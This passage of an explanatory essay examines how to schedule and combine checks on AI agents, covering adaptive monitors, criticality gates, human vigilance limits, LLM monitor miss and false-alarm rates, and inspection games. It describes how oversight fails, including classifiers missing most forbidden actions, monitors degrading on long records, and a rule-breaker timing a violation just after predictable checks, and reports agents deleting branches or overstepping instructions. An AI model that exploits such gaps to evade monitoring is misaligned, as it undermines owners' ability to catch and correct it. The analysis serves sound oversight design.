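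This would be partly due to the maximum interval. Twenty of the agent's steps take an hour, well within the 105 minutes she has (W − r). If she had let the interval grow to 50 steps, or two and a half hours, then after a series of clean checks the next one could have come after the deadline. Where harm can become final, she should therefore derive the maximum from the time to damage and her response time. Wang and colleagues include a maximum only to keep the interval from growing indefinitely, and their monitor reached it in 1.7% of its inspections.

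Missing a deviation is also worse under an adaptive schedule, because the owner thinks nothing is wrong and waits longer before checking again. If she overlooks the wrong addresses at step 77, she won't check again for 19 steps. A fixed schedule would give her another chance to notice them after five steps, or 15 minutes.

### What the experiments found

Wang and colleagues tested their monitor on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. Each task is a reported problem in an open-source Python project, and the agent solves it if the project's tests pass afterwards.

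The first experiments used fixed intervals between checks to test whether one interval suits every run. The agent was GPT-5-mini working through mini-swe-agent, a program that lets a model issue commands to a computer, and the monitor was GPT-5.2. Without a monitor, the agent had solved 145 tasks and failed 155. Among the 155 failed tasks, widening the interval from three steps to 15 cut the success rate from 23.87% to 14.19%, or from 37 tasks to 22. Among the 145 solved tasks, the success rate stayed at or above 88.28% at every interval, and the wider interval reduced the text the models processed by a third.

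Some of these successes and failures may be due to luck. The researchers sorted the tasks by the outcome of a single unmonitored attempt, and a second unmonitored attempt would probably have solved some of the 155 that failed and failed some of the 145 that succeeded. But this luck should affect short and long intervals alike, so it does not easily explain why 15 more tasks succeeded with the closest supervision than with the loosest.

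In the main experiment, a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did the work and GPT-5.2 again monitored it. The table gives the results for mini-swe-agent, and its figures cover the agent and the monitor together. Tokens are the pieces of text that models process.

| Schedule | What the monitor could do | Tasks solved | Checks per task | Tokens per task (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 17.00% | – | 1.42 |
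| Every 5 steps | Advise | 34.00% | 10.1 | 1.75 |
| Every 3 steps | Advise or replace a step | 45.67% | 12.5 | 1.18 |
| Every 5 steps | Advise or replace a step | 42.00% | 8.0 | 1.20 |
| Every 7 steps | Advise or replace a step | 33.33% | 5.1 | 1.03 |
| Adaptive (Cadence) | Advise or replace a step | 42.33% | 5.9 | 1.03 |

The adaptive monitor's success rate was 8.33 percentage points higher than that of a monitor that checked every five steps and could only give advice. But a monitor that checked every five steps and could also replace a step did about as well as the adaptive one, so the improvement came from the ability to replace steps. The adaptive schedule reduced the number of checks by about a quarter.

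The agent solved nine percentage points more tasks with the adaptive monitor than with a check every seven steps, which used almost the same number of tokens. Some of that difference may come from the adaptive monitor checking slightly more often and starting two steps earlier, rather than from its response to the agent's condition. Some may also be chance, since each success rate has a standard error of nearly three points. The agent solved the most tasks when it was checked every three steps, though the lead over the adaptive schedule was not statistically significant. Someone who cares far more about success than cost could therefore simply check often.

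The adaptive schedule's performance depends on its settings. When the interval grew by six steps instead of two after a mild finding, the success rate fell to 34%. Starting from seven steps instead of five lowered it to 36%. The standard setting did best of the five that Wang and colleagues report for these 300 tasks, so it may do somewhat less well on others.

On a second agent program, Moatless, the monitor raised the success rate from 24% to 39.67%. The next best result, 35.33%, came from the monitor described in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026), and the difference could be due to chance. That monitor doesn't need a checking interval because it applies fixed rules to every step before the agent carries it out. The rules look for patterns such as loops, and the monitor consults a language model only when a rule detects that the agent is drifting.

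Such rules need little enough computation to run at every step, but they detect only problems that someone has described in advance. When Wang and colleagues used them with mini-swe-agent, 152 tasks failed, and no rule raised an alarm in 35 of them. In those 35, the agent had changed the wrong part of the code, made a logical mistake or repaired only part of the problem, but its sequence of actions looked normal. *Learn then Bet* (2026) instead learns its rules for stepping in from complete records of past runs, although the finished monitor has access only to the run so far.

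### Supervision or help?

Part of the monitor's success probably comes from GPT-5.2 being a stronger model than Gemini 2.5 Flash and telling the agent what to do next at each check. In one example, the agent had added code to the wrong one of two routines for deleting database entries. The monitor stopped it from submitting the result and directed it to the other routine. The comparison does not include GPT-5.2 working on the tasks alone, so we don't know how many it would have solved by itself.

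The gains shrank as the agent got better. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest of the three agents, gained 25.33 percentage points from the monitor. Qwen3-Coder, which solved 37.67% of the tasks alone, gained 15. GPT-5-mini solved 48.33% alone and gained 4.67, while using about a third more tokens. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the length of the runs. GPT-5-mini finished in about 27 steps, so it was checked only three times on average, whereas Qwen3-Coder took 60 steps. Either way, an owner with a capable agent should not expect an improvement as large as Gemini's.

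Timing explains only a small share of the remaining failures. In 8.1% of 284 failed runs on the two agent programs, the monitor was too late, always because a short run on Moatless had ended before the first check. In about half of the failed runs, the monitor checked in time but misdiagnosed the fault or gave poor advice. In 39.4%, the agent accepted good advice but did not follow through on it.

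All the results measure whether the agent solved its task, not whether it did any damage along the way. An agent that repairs a fault but also uploads the company's source code to a public website counts as a success. The finding that healthy runs need few checks therefore applies only to the quality of the work. A run that is going well could still cause harm, since an agent may overstep its authority precisely because it is making good progress. These experiments don't show that the monitor's two verdicts would warn of that.

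### Checking by stakes

A schedule based on the agent's condition treats a harmless search and an irreversible deletion the same if they happen at the same point in the run. Spielberg and Azaria (2021), in *The Concept of Action Criticality in AI Safety*, propose choosing which actions to check by how much harm they could do. They give each action a criticality between 0 (minimal potential harm) and 1 (extremely high potential harm). The agent asks its human operator for permission only when the criticality exceeds a threshold, so the operator is free to do other things the rest of the time.

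To set the threshold, Spielberg and Azaria would collect a range of actions and ask several people whether the agent should request permission for each one, with the majority deciding. They would then choose the highest threshold that still catches, say, 95% of the actions that need permission. The other 5% would go ahead without it. If a migration includes 20 actions that the owner would want to approve, she should expect one of them to go ahead without her approval each time. The 95% is also not weighted by how bad each action is, so the one she misses could be the worst.

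Spielberg and Azaria argue that criticality is easier to judge than actual harm because it measures only potential harm. This is their reply to the objection that a program able to judge harm would need to understand human values about as well as a program that never did anything harmful, and so would be as hard to build as a safe agent. For example, whether it is harmful to send a secret military report to "B.M." depends on who B.M. is, but a model can rate the instruction as critical without knowing. It may also rate adding detergent to the laundry as critical because it has learned that detergent is dangerous. The operator then answers an unnecessary question, but the model needs far less intelligence than it would to recognise that detergent is safe in laundry and harmful in salad.

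One proposal gives three reasons to rate an action as critical. Its verb may be destructive and its object valuable, as when a robot smashes a laptop. The action may involve something dangerous, such as detergent. Or it may involve something so precious to the operator that the agent should always ask. This last category is meant for cases that require common sense because no single word signals danger, such as putting a baby on the balcony in freezing weather. The overall score could be the highest of the three scores or a weighted combination of them.

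Spielberg and Azaria did not build or test such a model, and the migration example shows why it would be hard. If the agent deletes a temporary table after every batch, a model that reacts to the word "delete" will interrupt the owner every time. After the first dozen requests, she may approve the rest without reading them, including one that would also delete the archive of old invoices. The model would give a low score to saving the customer list in a folder, although a former supplier can open that folder. To rate this action correctly, it would need to know who has access, which the command does not show. Steps that are harmless on their own can also cause harm together, as when an agent writes a confidential summary and then e-mails it.

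More recent systems make a check stricter when the stakes are higher. *AgentTether* (2026) describes a monitor that runs after every tool call and every piece of text. One of its four tests measures how far the current action has strayed in meaning from what the agent is supposed to be doing. The monitor allows a large distance when the agent is only gathering information, but only a small one when the action is destructive. A language model then reviews the high-risk cases before the monitor intervenes, which should reduce false alarms.

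### Combining likelihood and stakes

The model by Zhou and colleagues includes only the likelihood that each step goes wrong, and criticality measures only the harm that could result. The owner needs both. A check is worth its cost, c, if the chance of a deviation, multiplied by the damage and by the chance that the check prevents it, exceeds c. Suppose a check costs $2, as before, and prevents the damage in 80% of cases, and the owner makes the following rough estimates.

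| Step | Chance of a deviation | Damage | Average damage prevented by one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the fields | 5% | $2,000 | $80 |
| Copying one batch | 0.1% | $200 | $0.16 |
| Deleting the old database | 0.5% | $100,000 | $400 |

She should clearly check the field list and the deletion. Checking each of the 160 batches would cost $320 and prevent less than $26 of damage. But faults in the records stay visible, so one check after every 20 batches can cover all 20. Each of these checks costs $2 and prevents up to $3.20 of damage, as long as most of the harm from a bad batch has not happened by then. Lengthening the interval after clean checks could save her a few more dollars on the batches.

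The deletion needs an approval gate because checking the database an hour earlier or later would not prevent the $100,000 loss. Any other step that does its damage immediately needs one too, even if the run has gone well until then.

These estimates are guesses, and an owner will seldom have records good enough to improve them. She hardly needs better estimates for the most important decisions. Even if checking the deletion prevented only one hundredth of the damage she expects, the check would still be worth twice what it costs.

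## How reliable is each check?

Most of the calculations so far assumed that the owner has a detection probability (q) of 0.8. In practice, q depends on who inspects the work, how long they have been inspecting, how rare faults are and how hard the faults are to see. The owner can inspect the migration herself, have another AI model read the agent's record, or rely on the agent to check its own work.

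### People who watch for a long time

In 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth reported that people watching for occasional brief signals detect fewer of them over time, with a clear decline after the first half hour. A telephone call, a long break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging participants to pay attention had no effect. Klein and Feltmate (2025) review the research since then in *The vigilance decrement*. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* reports that the decline typically appears within 20 to 35 minutes, and that half of it occurs in the first 15.

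Researchers disagree about why an observer comes to report fewer signals. She may become less able to tell a signal from its background (lower sensitivity), or she may want more evidence before reporting one (a stricter criterion). Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that either change lowers the share of signals detected, so that measure cannot separate the two. A meta-analysis described by Klein and Feltmate found a loss of sensitivity in the vast majority of 138 experimental conditions. More recent work challenges that result, partly because many of the studies recorded too few false alarms to measure sensitivity well. An observer who has stopped looking also reports fewer signals and fewer false alarms, so this third explanation is hard to tell apart from the other two.

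These findings favour short checks over continuous watching. In an early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. They also cite the psychologist Donald Broadbent's conclusion that detection does not decline for signals that stay in view. An owner who spends ten minutes an hour looking for corrupted records, which remain in the database, should therefore be little affected by this decline. A supervisor who checks 20 agents in turn without a break, looking for single bad commands, has a task much more like that of Mackworth's participants.

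### People who seldom find anything

People also miss more when there is rarely anything to find. In a visual search task run by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, participants missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, but 30% when only one display in 100 did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the same effect even in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

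The owner works under similar conditions. If her agent deviates once in 100 hours, there is a new fault to find in about one check in 100 when she checks every hour, and in about one in 1,000 when she checks every six minutes. Her q may therefore fall as she checks more often, and the formula for the best interval does not include this effect.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, participants became much more reluctant to report one (a shift of 1.8 standard deviations), but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not change reliably. Under the standard model of such decisions, suppose an inspector starts with 7% misses and 7% false alarms, then becomes more reluctant to report faults until she misses 30% of them. If her ability to detect faults stays the same,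 her false alarm rate will fall below 1%.

The size of the shift is uncertain. The effect was larger in small studies than in large ones, possibly because studies with weak results went unpublished. It was also stronger when participants learned after every display whether they had been right. An owner seldom gets such quick feedback, so she may be less affected than the participants were.

A recent experiment suggests that mind wandering is another cause of misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays each. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for some participants and in 50% for the others. After one in four displays, participants said whether they had been thinking about something else. They were less accurate when they had, and in most of the analyses mind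 wandering explained the misses better than the target's rarity did. Dewis and colleagues still conclude that rarity probably has some direct effect, because statistical models that included such an effect fitted almost as well.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried. Neither forcing people to respond more slowly nor having two people search together helped. Only bursts of displays with frequent targets and immediate feedback improved detection, and they also caused more false alarms. In mammography, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding test images with known tumours did no better than having two people screen every image.

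The owner could similarly plant wrong addresses in a copy of the new database, which would also give her an estimate of q. If she finds 16 of 20 planted errors, her estimate is 0.8, though the true value could easily be between 0.58 and 0.92. The estimate would probably be too high for her normal work, because she would be expecting errors during the test.

### People who supervise AI agents

An agent's log differs from letters on a screen because a fault in it can be visible and still look right. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a silent defect. Participants were often highly confident while missing the silent defects, so confidence is a poor guide to q. Some made only general checks or never produced the evidence that would have revealed the defect, and others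 misread the evidence they had.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that some developers who use such agents at work treat passing tests as a guarantee that the agent's code is correct. In the migration, a test that compares row counts would pass even if every invoice address were wrong.

The largest reported test of human approval comes from Anthropic, which compared people with a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe) in its programming tool Claude Code. According to hyrax.dev, the human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). People stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more approval requests. The classifier's rate stayed flat regardless of session length, as Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* also states.

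Anthropic sells the product that did well in this comparison, so the result should be independently repeated. But the decline over a session fits the laboratory research, and 13.6% is so low that even a much higher rate would leave most of the dangerous commands unstopped. People seem to do better with larger decisions. In ordinary use, they approve 97% of single requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Most single requests are presumably harmless, so approving most of them isn't necessarily a mistake, but the difference is another reason to check the field list rather than every batch.

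### Another model as inspector

A model does not tire, but its detection rate can be misleading. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, simulated a customer-support desk where the correct course of every run is known, and inserted one fault at a time into correct runs. A modest-sized model (14 billion parameters) then judged them. When it saw only the customer's request and the final reply, it flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged, even though nothing it saw could have revealed those faults.

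The model could not have detected any of these faults, because it saw exactly the same text as in the faultless versions of the same runs, and it flagged both versions equally often. Mohammadi therefore subtracts the flag rate on the faultless runs from the detection rate. The model appeared to detect 84% of the faults that broke the outcome, but only 39 percentage points remained after this correction. The owner should ask for both rates, since a monitor that raises an alarm at every check has a q of 1.

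The same model did far better when Mohammadi told it to check each step. It flagged every fault of the four kinds and none of 100 faultless runs. The owner's monitor probably won't do as well, because the test used a scripted support desk, where few harmless events look like faults. Even in this test, finding no false alarms in 100 runs is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%.

Longer records are harder to judge. Several studies have asked models to find the step that caused a run to fail, mostly using a collection of records called Who&When. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), the accuracy of all three methods fell to almost zero on records of 93 to 130 steps. Newer methods do better. *DeFA* (2026), which traces how steps depend on one another, identifies the right step in 45.8% of records with 11 to 32 steps and in 17.2% of those with 33 to 130. Random guessing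 would be right at most 3% of the time in the longer group.

Stronger monitors also help. In *FALAT* (2026), small models working alone almost never found the faulty step. Claude Sonnet 4, the strongest model tested alone, found it in 38.8% of machine-generated records, which had at most ten steps, but in only 18.9% of records from human-built systems, which were generally longer. *FALAT*'s proposed method reached 46.0% and 29.1%, respectively. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) also found that leading models were more robust than small open models on long records. It reports that monitors make opposite mistakes, both overlooking an agent that keeps repeating a failed action and condemning correct steps for breaking rules the monitors invented.

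These figures understate how often a monitor would notice that something is wrong, because naming the exact step is harder. Some of the failures may come from the tests themselves. *DoVer* (2025) raised GPT-4o's success from 6% to 24% by improving the instructions, and found that some of the answers people had marked as correct were uncertain. The models in several of these studies are also well behind the best ones of late 2026. But the owner needs to know roughly which step went wrong to return the agent to its last sound state, and her 200-step migration is longer than any of these records.

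Giving the monitor a shorter extract of the agent's record could help it raise alarms early enough. Felicia and colleagues found that their language-model monitor gave 71% of its alarms early enough on records of three to eight steps, but only 47% on records of 15 to 20. In a separate test that varied how much of the record the monitor saw, it gave 59% of its alarms early enough when shown the current step and the five before it, compared with 52% for the current step alone and 55% for the whole record so far. The differences are small, and a six-step extract would not show that the agent had read a confidential file 50 steps before sending an e-mail. Adding a list of the files opened so far would avoid that problem.

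Success on short records also does not guarantee success on long ones. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) varied the length of an agent's record from two to 64 turns. Two of seven monitors that were nearly perfect on short records were barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their earlier results predicted the drop. The owner would have to test her monitor on records as long as her agent's.

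The kind of fault matters at least as much. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test that placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The agent might, for example, have to work out which of two similar items it was allowed to change. Anthropic's classifier missed 115 of 142 forbidden actions, or 81%, and blocked 20% of the permitted ones. Another Claude model decided which actions were forbidden, with some human verification, so the exact figure is open to dispute. But the gap between 11% missed in one test and 81% in another is far too large for labelling errors to explain, so a monitor has a different q for each kind of deviation.

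### The agent as its own inspector

The agent is closest to the work and may run checks without being asked. In *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, Jiang and Colditz (2026) studied this habit as epidemiologists study smoking, by following 106 agents through the same 20 data-analysis tasks in the same order. The agents were built on nine models from five developers, and each kept a notebook from one task to the next. Nobody told them to check anything. An agent counted as checking if it examined the data before deciding how to analyse them, for instance by checking whether the body-mass figures were in valid units. The study therefore measured whether agents checked their data, not whether they reviewed their own answers.

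The agents gave a wrong or missing answer in 631 of 2,120 tasks, or 30%. Agents that had checked more often in earlier tasks did better in the next one. Each additional standard deviation of checking was associated with 18% lower odds of a wrong or missing answer (95% confidence interval: 2% to 33%). For an agent with the average error rate, that would mean an error rate of 26% instead of 30%. If checking caused the improvement, about 7% of the wrong answers would have been avoided had every agent checked as often as the top quarter did.

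Jiang and Colditz warn that checking may not have made the agents' answers more accurate. They adjusted for the model and the task, and they counted only checking that came before the answer in question, so a wrong answer cannot have caused the checking. But the agents chose how often to check, and something else may have influenced both the checking and the answers. If an agent happened to write good notes in its first tasks, for example, those notes might have led it both to check the data and to choose the right method. The confidence interval also comes close to 1, which would mean no association.

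Agents checked less often over time, in 83% of the first ten tasks and 68% of the last ten, but wrong answers fell slightly, from 31% to 29%. Checking may still have been useful, since the later tasks may have been easier or the agents may have learned from their notes. But the decline shows that the owner cannot assume an agent that checks often early on will still do so at step 180.

An experiment could answer the causal question by telling a random half of the agents to check. Jiang and Colditz chose not to assign the behaviour because an agent that checks when told to shows obedience rather than habit. But obedience is what matters to the owner, who would write "look at 20 old records before you match the fields" into the task and want to know how much that instruction improves the result.

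Noticing a fault also doesn't help if the agent carries on anyway. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In a third of them, the fault was noticed during the run, but the response never removed its effects. In most runs, the record already contained enough evidence to justify stopping. The sample contains only failures, so it leaves out runs in which an agent found and repaired its own mistake, and AI tools helped classify the faults. Still, an owner who reads "this address looks odd" in the log should not assume that the agent acted on it.

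### Misses that two inspectors share

A second monitor can catch faults that the first overlooks, but it adds little if both overlook the same ones. An agent's faults are those it failed to recognise itself, and a monitor with the same training may fail to recognise them too.

Suppose the old database has 100 fields, and the agent misunderstands ten of them because their names are ambiguous. A monitor built on the same model also misunderstands ten, so it is right on 90% of the fields. If both misunderstand the same ten, the monitor will approve all of the agent's mistakes, even if it is asked three times. Its q for this migration is then zero.

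The study by Jiang and Colditz gives a rough measure of how much the errors of similar agents overlap. When two agents built on the same model did the same task, exactly one was wrong in 19% of pairs. If 30% of the answers in these pairs were wrong, as in the study as a whole, then both agents were wrong in about 20% of pairs, compared with 9% if their errors had been independent. On that assumption, when one agent was wrong, the other was also wrong about two times in three. Part of this overlap comes from tasks that would be hard for any model, so a monitor from another developer would share some of it. Two agents can also be wrong in different ways, and comparing their answers would then still reveal a problem.

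People also repeat their misses, at least when a target is hard to see. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, showed participants the same displays twice, mixed in with others. Misses were almost entirely random when the letters were clear and the background was plain, so a second look was about as likely to find a missed target as the first look had been. But when the letters varied in contrast and the background was noisy, participants missed some targets both times more often than chance would explain, especially the faint ones.

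Their method of separating the two kinds of miss would also work for an owner with planted errors. Let P₁ and P₂ be the shares of faults missed in the first and second round, and P₁₂ the share missed in both. The share that the inspector would miss every time is then

d = (P₁₂ − P₁P₂)/(1 − P₁ − P₂ + P₁₂)

If a supervisor misses 20% of faults in each round and 12% in both, then d, the share of faults she never finds, is 11%. In each round she also misses one in ten of the rest at random. Three checks would leave 11.2% of all faults undiscovered, compared with 0.8% if her misses were independent. Nearly all of the improvement over a single check would come from the second check.

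More checks by the same inspector therefore soon add little, and the owner gains more from an inspector who has different information. Mohammadi's model found the support desk's fault by reading the steps once. It could not have found the fault by reading the final reply, even 100 times, because the reply did not show it. For the ambiguous fields, a telephone call to the accountant who uses them would tell the owner more than having another model read their names.

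### When most alarms are false

A monitor can recognise most deviations (a high q) and still send the owner mostly false alarms. Suppose it makes 10,000 checks, and a deviation is present in ten of them. If it recognises 90% of deviations and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other checks, it will send nine correct alerts and about 100 false ones, so only about 8% of its alerts will be correct.

In general, if a share π of the checks meets a deviation and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

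πq/(πq + (1 − π)f)

When deviations are rare, the share of alerts that are real depends much more on the false-alarm rate f than on the detection rate q. Catching every deviation without changing f would raise that share only from 8% to 9%, while halving f would raise it to 15%. The share also rises when the agent deviates more often. With 100 deviations in 10,000 checks, almost half of the original monitor's alerts would be real.

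The owner can have a second monitor examine each alert and pass on only those it confirms. The table below shows the effect if the second monitor is as good as the first and errs independently. The last row shows the opposite arrangement, in which both monitors check everything and either can raise an alert.

| Arrangement | Deviations reported, of 10 | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
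|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 9.0 | 100 | 8% |
| A second monitor must confirm each alert | 8.1 | 1 | 89% |
| Either of two monitors can raise the alarm | 9.9 | 199 | 5% |

Confirmation requires only 109 extra checks, so the second monitor can be slow and thorough. But it only reviews the first monitor's alerts, so it cannot catch deviations that the first monitor missed. It also cannot remove false alarms that both monitors raise. If half of the first monitor's false alarms come from harmless deletions of temporary tables, and both monitors react to the word "delete", about 50 false alarms will remain.

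besthub.dev's *What Problem Does Claude Code's Auto Mode Actually Solve?* describes Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code as a fast filter that deliberately blocks too much, followed by a slower model that reasons about whatever the filter has flagged. The misbehaviour it is meant to stop includes cases from Anthropic's incident log, such as an agent that misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code project.

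gu-log (2026) gives the error rates. On 10,000 real actions, the second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%, and on 1,000 artificial data leaks from 1.8% to 5.7%. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. If ten of 10,000 actions overstepped, the first stage alone would catch about nine and raise 849 false alarms, while both stages together would catch about eight and raise 40.

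Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on the cost of a miss. If a false alarm costs the owner $20 in lost work, confirmation with the monitors in the table saves her almost $2,000 in 10,000 checks but lets 0.9 more deviations through. She therefore comes out ahead if an extra miss costs less than about $2,200, as a bad batch of records does at $200. Deletion of the old database would cost $100,000, so for that risk she should let either monitor raise the alarm and accept the interruptions.

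Fewer false alarms may also make the owner a better inspector. If she read all 10,000 records, one in 1,000 would contain a deviation, a lower rate than in Wolfe's hardest condition. The rate would be one in 12 among a single monitor's alerts and nearly nine in ten among confirmed alerts. The visual-search studies suggest that she would overlook fewer real deviations when reading only alerts, but she would not see any that the monitors missed.

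## What changes when the agent knows it may be checked?

In the calculations so far, the agent went wrong by accident. It deviated about once in 100 hours however often the owner checked, so her checks could limit the damage but not the number of deviations. An agent that chooses whether to break a rule can take the checks into account. It may break fewer rules because it might be checked, but it may also wait to break them until it expects no check.

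### The inspection game

Suppose a freelance contractor does the migration instead of an AI agent. After each batch, he should compare the new records with the old ones. He could instead skip the comparison and claim he did it, which saves him $10 worth of time. If the owner checks that batch, she finds out and deducts $90 from his fee. A check costs her $2 and prevents the $100 of damage that an uncompared batch would cause.

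| | Owner checks | Owner does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor compares the records | He gets $0, she loses $2 | He gets $0, she loses $0 |
| Contractor skips the comparison | He loses $90, she loses $2 | He gains $10, she loses $100 |

If she always checked, he would never skip, and she would waste $2 on every batch. If she never checked, he would always skip. In the only equilibrium, meaning an outcome where neither can do better by changing alone, she checks at random and he skips at random.

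Let a be the probability that she checks a batch, g his gain from an unchecked violation and F his loss from a checked one. Skipping gives him (1 − a)g − aF on average, and doing the work gives him nothing. He will always skip if this amount is positive and never skip if it is negative, so he varies his behaviour only if it is zero:

a = g/(g + F)

Now let v be the probability that he skips the comparison, c the cost of a check and d the damage it prevents. A check saves her vd on average, so she varies her behaviour only if this equals c:

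v = c/d

With g = 10, F = 90, c = 2 and d = 100, she checks 10% of the batches and he skips 2% of the comparisons. Her average loss is $2 per batch: 20 cents for checks and $1.80 in damage from skipped comparisons she didn't check. If a check detects a violation only 80% of the time (q = 0.8), her checking rate rises to 12.5% and his skipping rate to 2.5%.

### Why a heavier penalty may not reduce violations

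The contractor's gain and loss determine how often the owner checks, and the owner's costs and damage determine how often the contractor breaks the rule.

Suppose she raises the deduction from $90 to $190. If she kept checking 10% of the batches, he would lose $10 on average each time he skipped a comparison, so he would stop skipping them. She would then have no reason to pay for checks and would cut back, and once she checked fewer than 5% of the batches, he would gain by skipping again. In the new equilibrium, she checks 5% and he still skips 2%. She still loses $2 per batch on average, but only 10 cents of that is now spent on checks.

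Tsebelis (1990) argued that, between criminals and the police, heavier penalties have no effect on crime at equilibrium under a wide variety of conditions. Gary Becker had shown in 1968 that the best deterrent combines the highest possible penalty with the least possible effort at detection. According to Spengler, Tsebelis showed that Becker's result holds only if the chance of detection does not depend on what offenders do.

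The owner can reduce violations by making checks cheaper. If a program checks a batch for two cents, the contractor's violation rate falls from 2% to 0.02%. Making the violation more tempting would not raise his rate, because the owner would check more often. If skipping saved him $30 instead of $10, she would check 25% of the batches and he would still skip 2%.

These results depend on both sides adjusting fully to each other. If an owner raises the penalty but keeps her checking rate fixed for six months, she will see fewer violations during that time. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) questions the result on other grounds. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which successful behaviour spreads through a population, and argues that the paradox disappears when the population is finite.

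### Committing to a checking rate

The owner does much better if she can commit to a checking rate in advance. Suppose she announces that she will check 11% of the batches, and the contractor believes her. Skipping a comparison would now cost him $1 on average, so he compares every batch. She pays 22 cents per batch for checks and suffers no damage, whereas without the commitment she lost $2. A heavier penalty now helps her, as Becker expected. With a deduction of $190, she needs to check only 6% of the batches, which costs her 12 cents per batch.

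Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, consider it natural for an inspector to act as a leader, announcing a strategy and committing to it. This commitment is hard to keep because the owner has to go on paying for checks that find nothing. If she starts skipping them and the contractor notices, they are back in the original game. She can resist the temptation by having a program choose batches at random and check them, and by letting the contractor see how many checks it has done.

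Commitment also has a drawback when a check can still repair the harm. In *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games*, Leshem and Tabbach model an enforcer who can either commit first to a level of enforcement or wait and match it to the violations that occur. They find that the value of committing varies with the circumstances. An owner who has promised to check exactly 11% of the batches would have to ignore a suspicious one that the program didn't choose. She can avoid this by committing to a minimum rate, which leaves her free to check more.

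### Predictable or random timing

Checking at fully random times that average T apart, rather than at fixed intervals of T, doubles the mean detection delay from T/2 to T. This has no benefit if deviations are accidents. But a contractor who knows that his supervisor checks every hour on the hour can open the salary file at one minute past, copy it and close it 20 minutes later. No penalty, however heavy, will deter him, because he knows a check will not catch him.

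If checks are timed fully at random, the chance of one in the next few minutes is the same no matter how long ago the last one was. *Statistical Constraints* (2014) calls such an inspection plan "memoryless" and requires it in a scheduling problem for five inspectors. Each unit should be inspected every five days on average, and the program rejects a plan if a statistical test shows that the intervals between inspections differ too much from an exponential distribution, which is memoryless.

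The owner can generate such intervals by multiplying 60 minutes by the negative natural logarithm of a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is 0.5, she waits 42 minutes, and if it is 0.9, she waits six. The contractor's 20-minute violation now has a 28% chance of coinciding with a check, no matter when he starts. If he gains $10 from it, a penalty of about $26 is enough to deter him.

But the intervals can be long. If the random number is 0.05, she waits three hours. Some faults, like the wrong invoice addresses, must be found within 105 minutes. If a check never misses such a fault, random checks averaging one an hour find it in time 83% of the time, while regular hourly checks always do.

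Outside inspectors of AI developers also have to choose between scheduled and unannounced checks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a predictable schedule may give a developer time to curate documents or influence its staff, so that evaluators don't see how it normally operates. It notes that unannounced inspections are standard in nuclear safeguards, at food and drug factories, and in British food hygiene enforcement. Still, it suggests that evaluators could combine periodic reviews, as a baseline, with reviews after particular events.

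### Incentives and information

*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) calculates when a regulator should inspect a firm. The firm's effort makes good quality more likely to arise and to last, but the regulator cannot see the effort. An inspection reveals the current quality to the public, and the firm earns more when its reputation is good. The regulator commits to the cheapest inspection schedule that makes full effort worthwhile for the firm and provides the information the regulator wants.

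If the regulator cares only about incentives, the best schedule is random, with the same chance of an inspection at every moment. The firm works hard only if the next inspection is likely to come soon enough. If the chance of an inspection varied, the regulator would have to keep it high enough to motivate the firm even when it was lowest, and would pay for more inspections than necessary the rest of the time.

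If the main purpose is information, regular reviews are best. Just after an inspection, the regulator knows the quality and would learn little by looking again, but a random schedule sometimes makes it return that soon. Varas and colleagues give the example of aircraft, which American rules require airlines to inspect every 400 to 600 flight hours. Airlines have their own reasons to care about safety, and an inspector who finds a hazard can prevent a disaster. Restaurants usually get random hygiene inspections because they could otherwise clean up just before a scheduled one.

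When both purposes matter, the best schedule combines fixed and random timing. After each inspection, the firm has a fixed period without inspections. At the end of that period, the regulator inspects some of the firms and puts the rest in a pool, from which it picks firms to inspect at random at a constant rate. The length of the inspection-free period may depend on the result of the last inspection.

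Firms still have a reason to work during the free period, because quality is persistent and neglect can show at the next inspection. The contractor likewise has a reason to do his comparisons properly, since bad records stay in the database. But he could open and close the salary file during the free period without leaving anything that a later check of the database would find.

The table compares four schedules that all average one check an hour. The figures assume perfect checks.

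| Schedule | Mean delay for a lasting fault | Chance of finding it within 105 minutes | Chance of catching a 20-minute violation begun right after a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every full hour | 30 minutes | 100% | 0% |
| At a random minute of each hour | 35 minutes | 99.7% | 6% |
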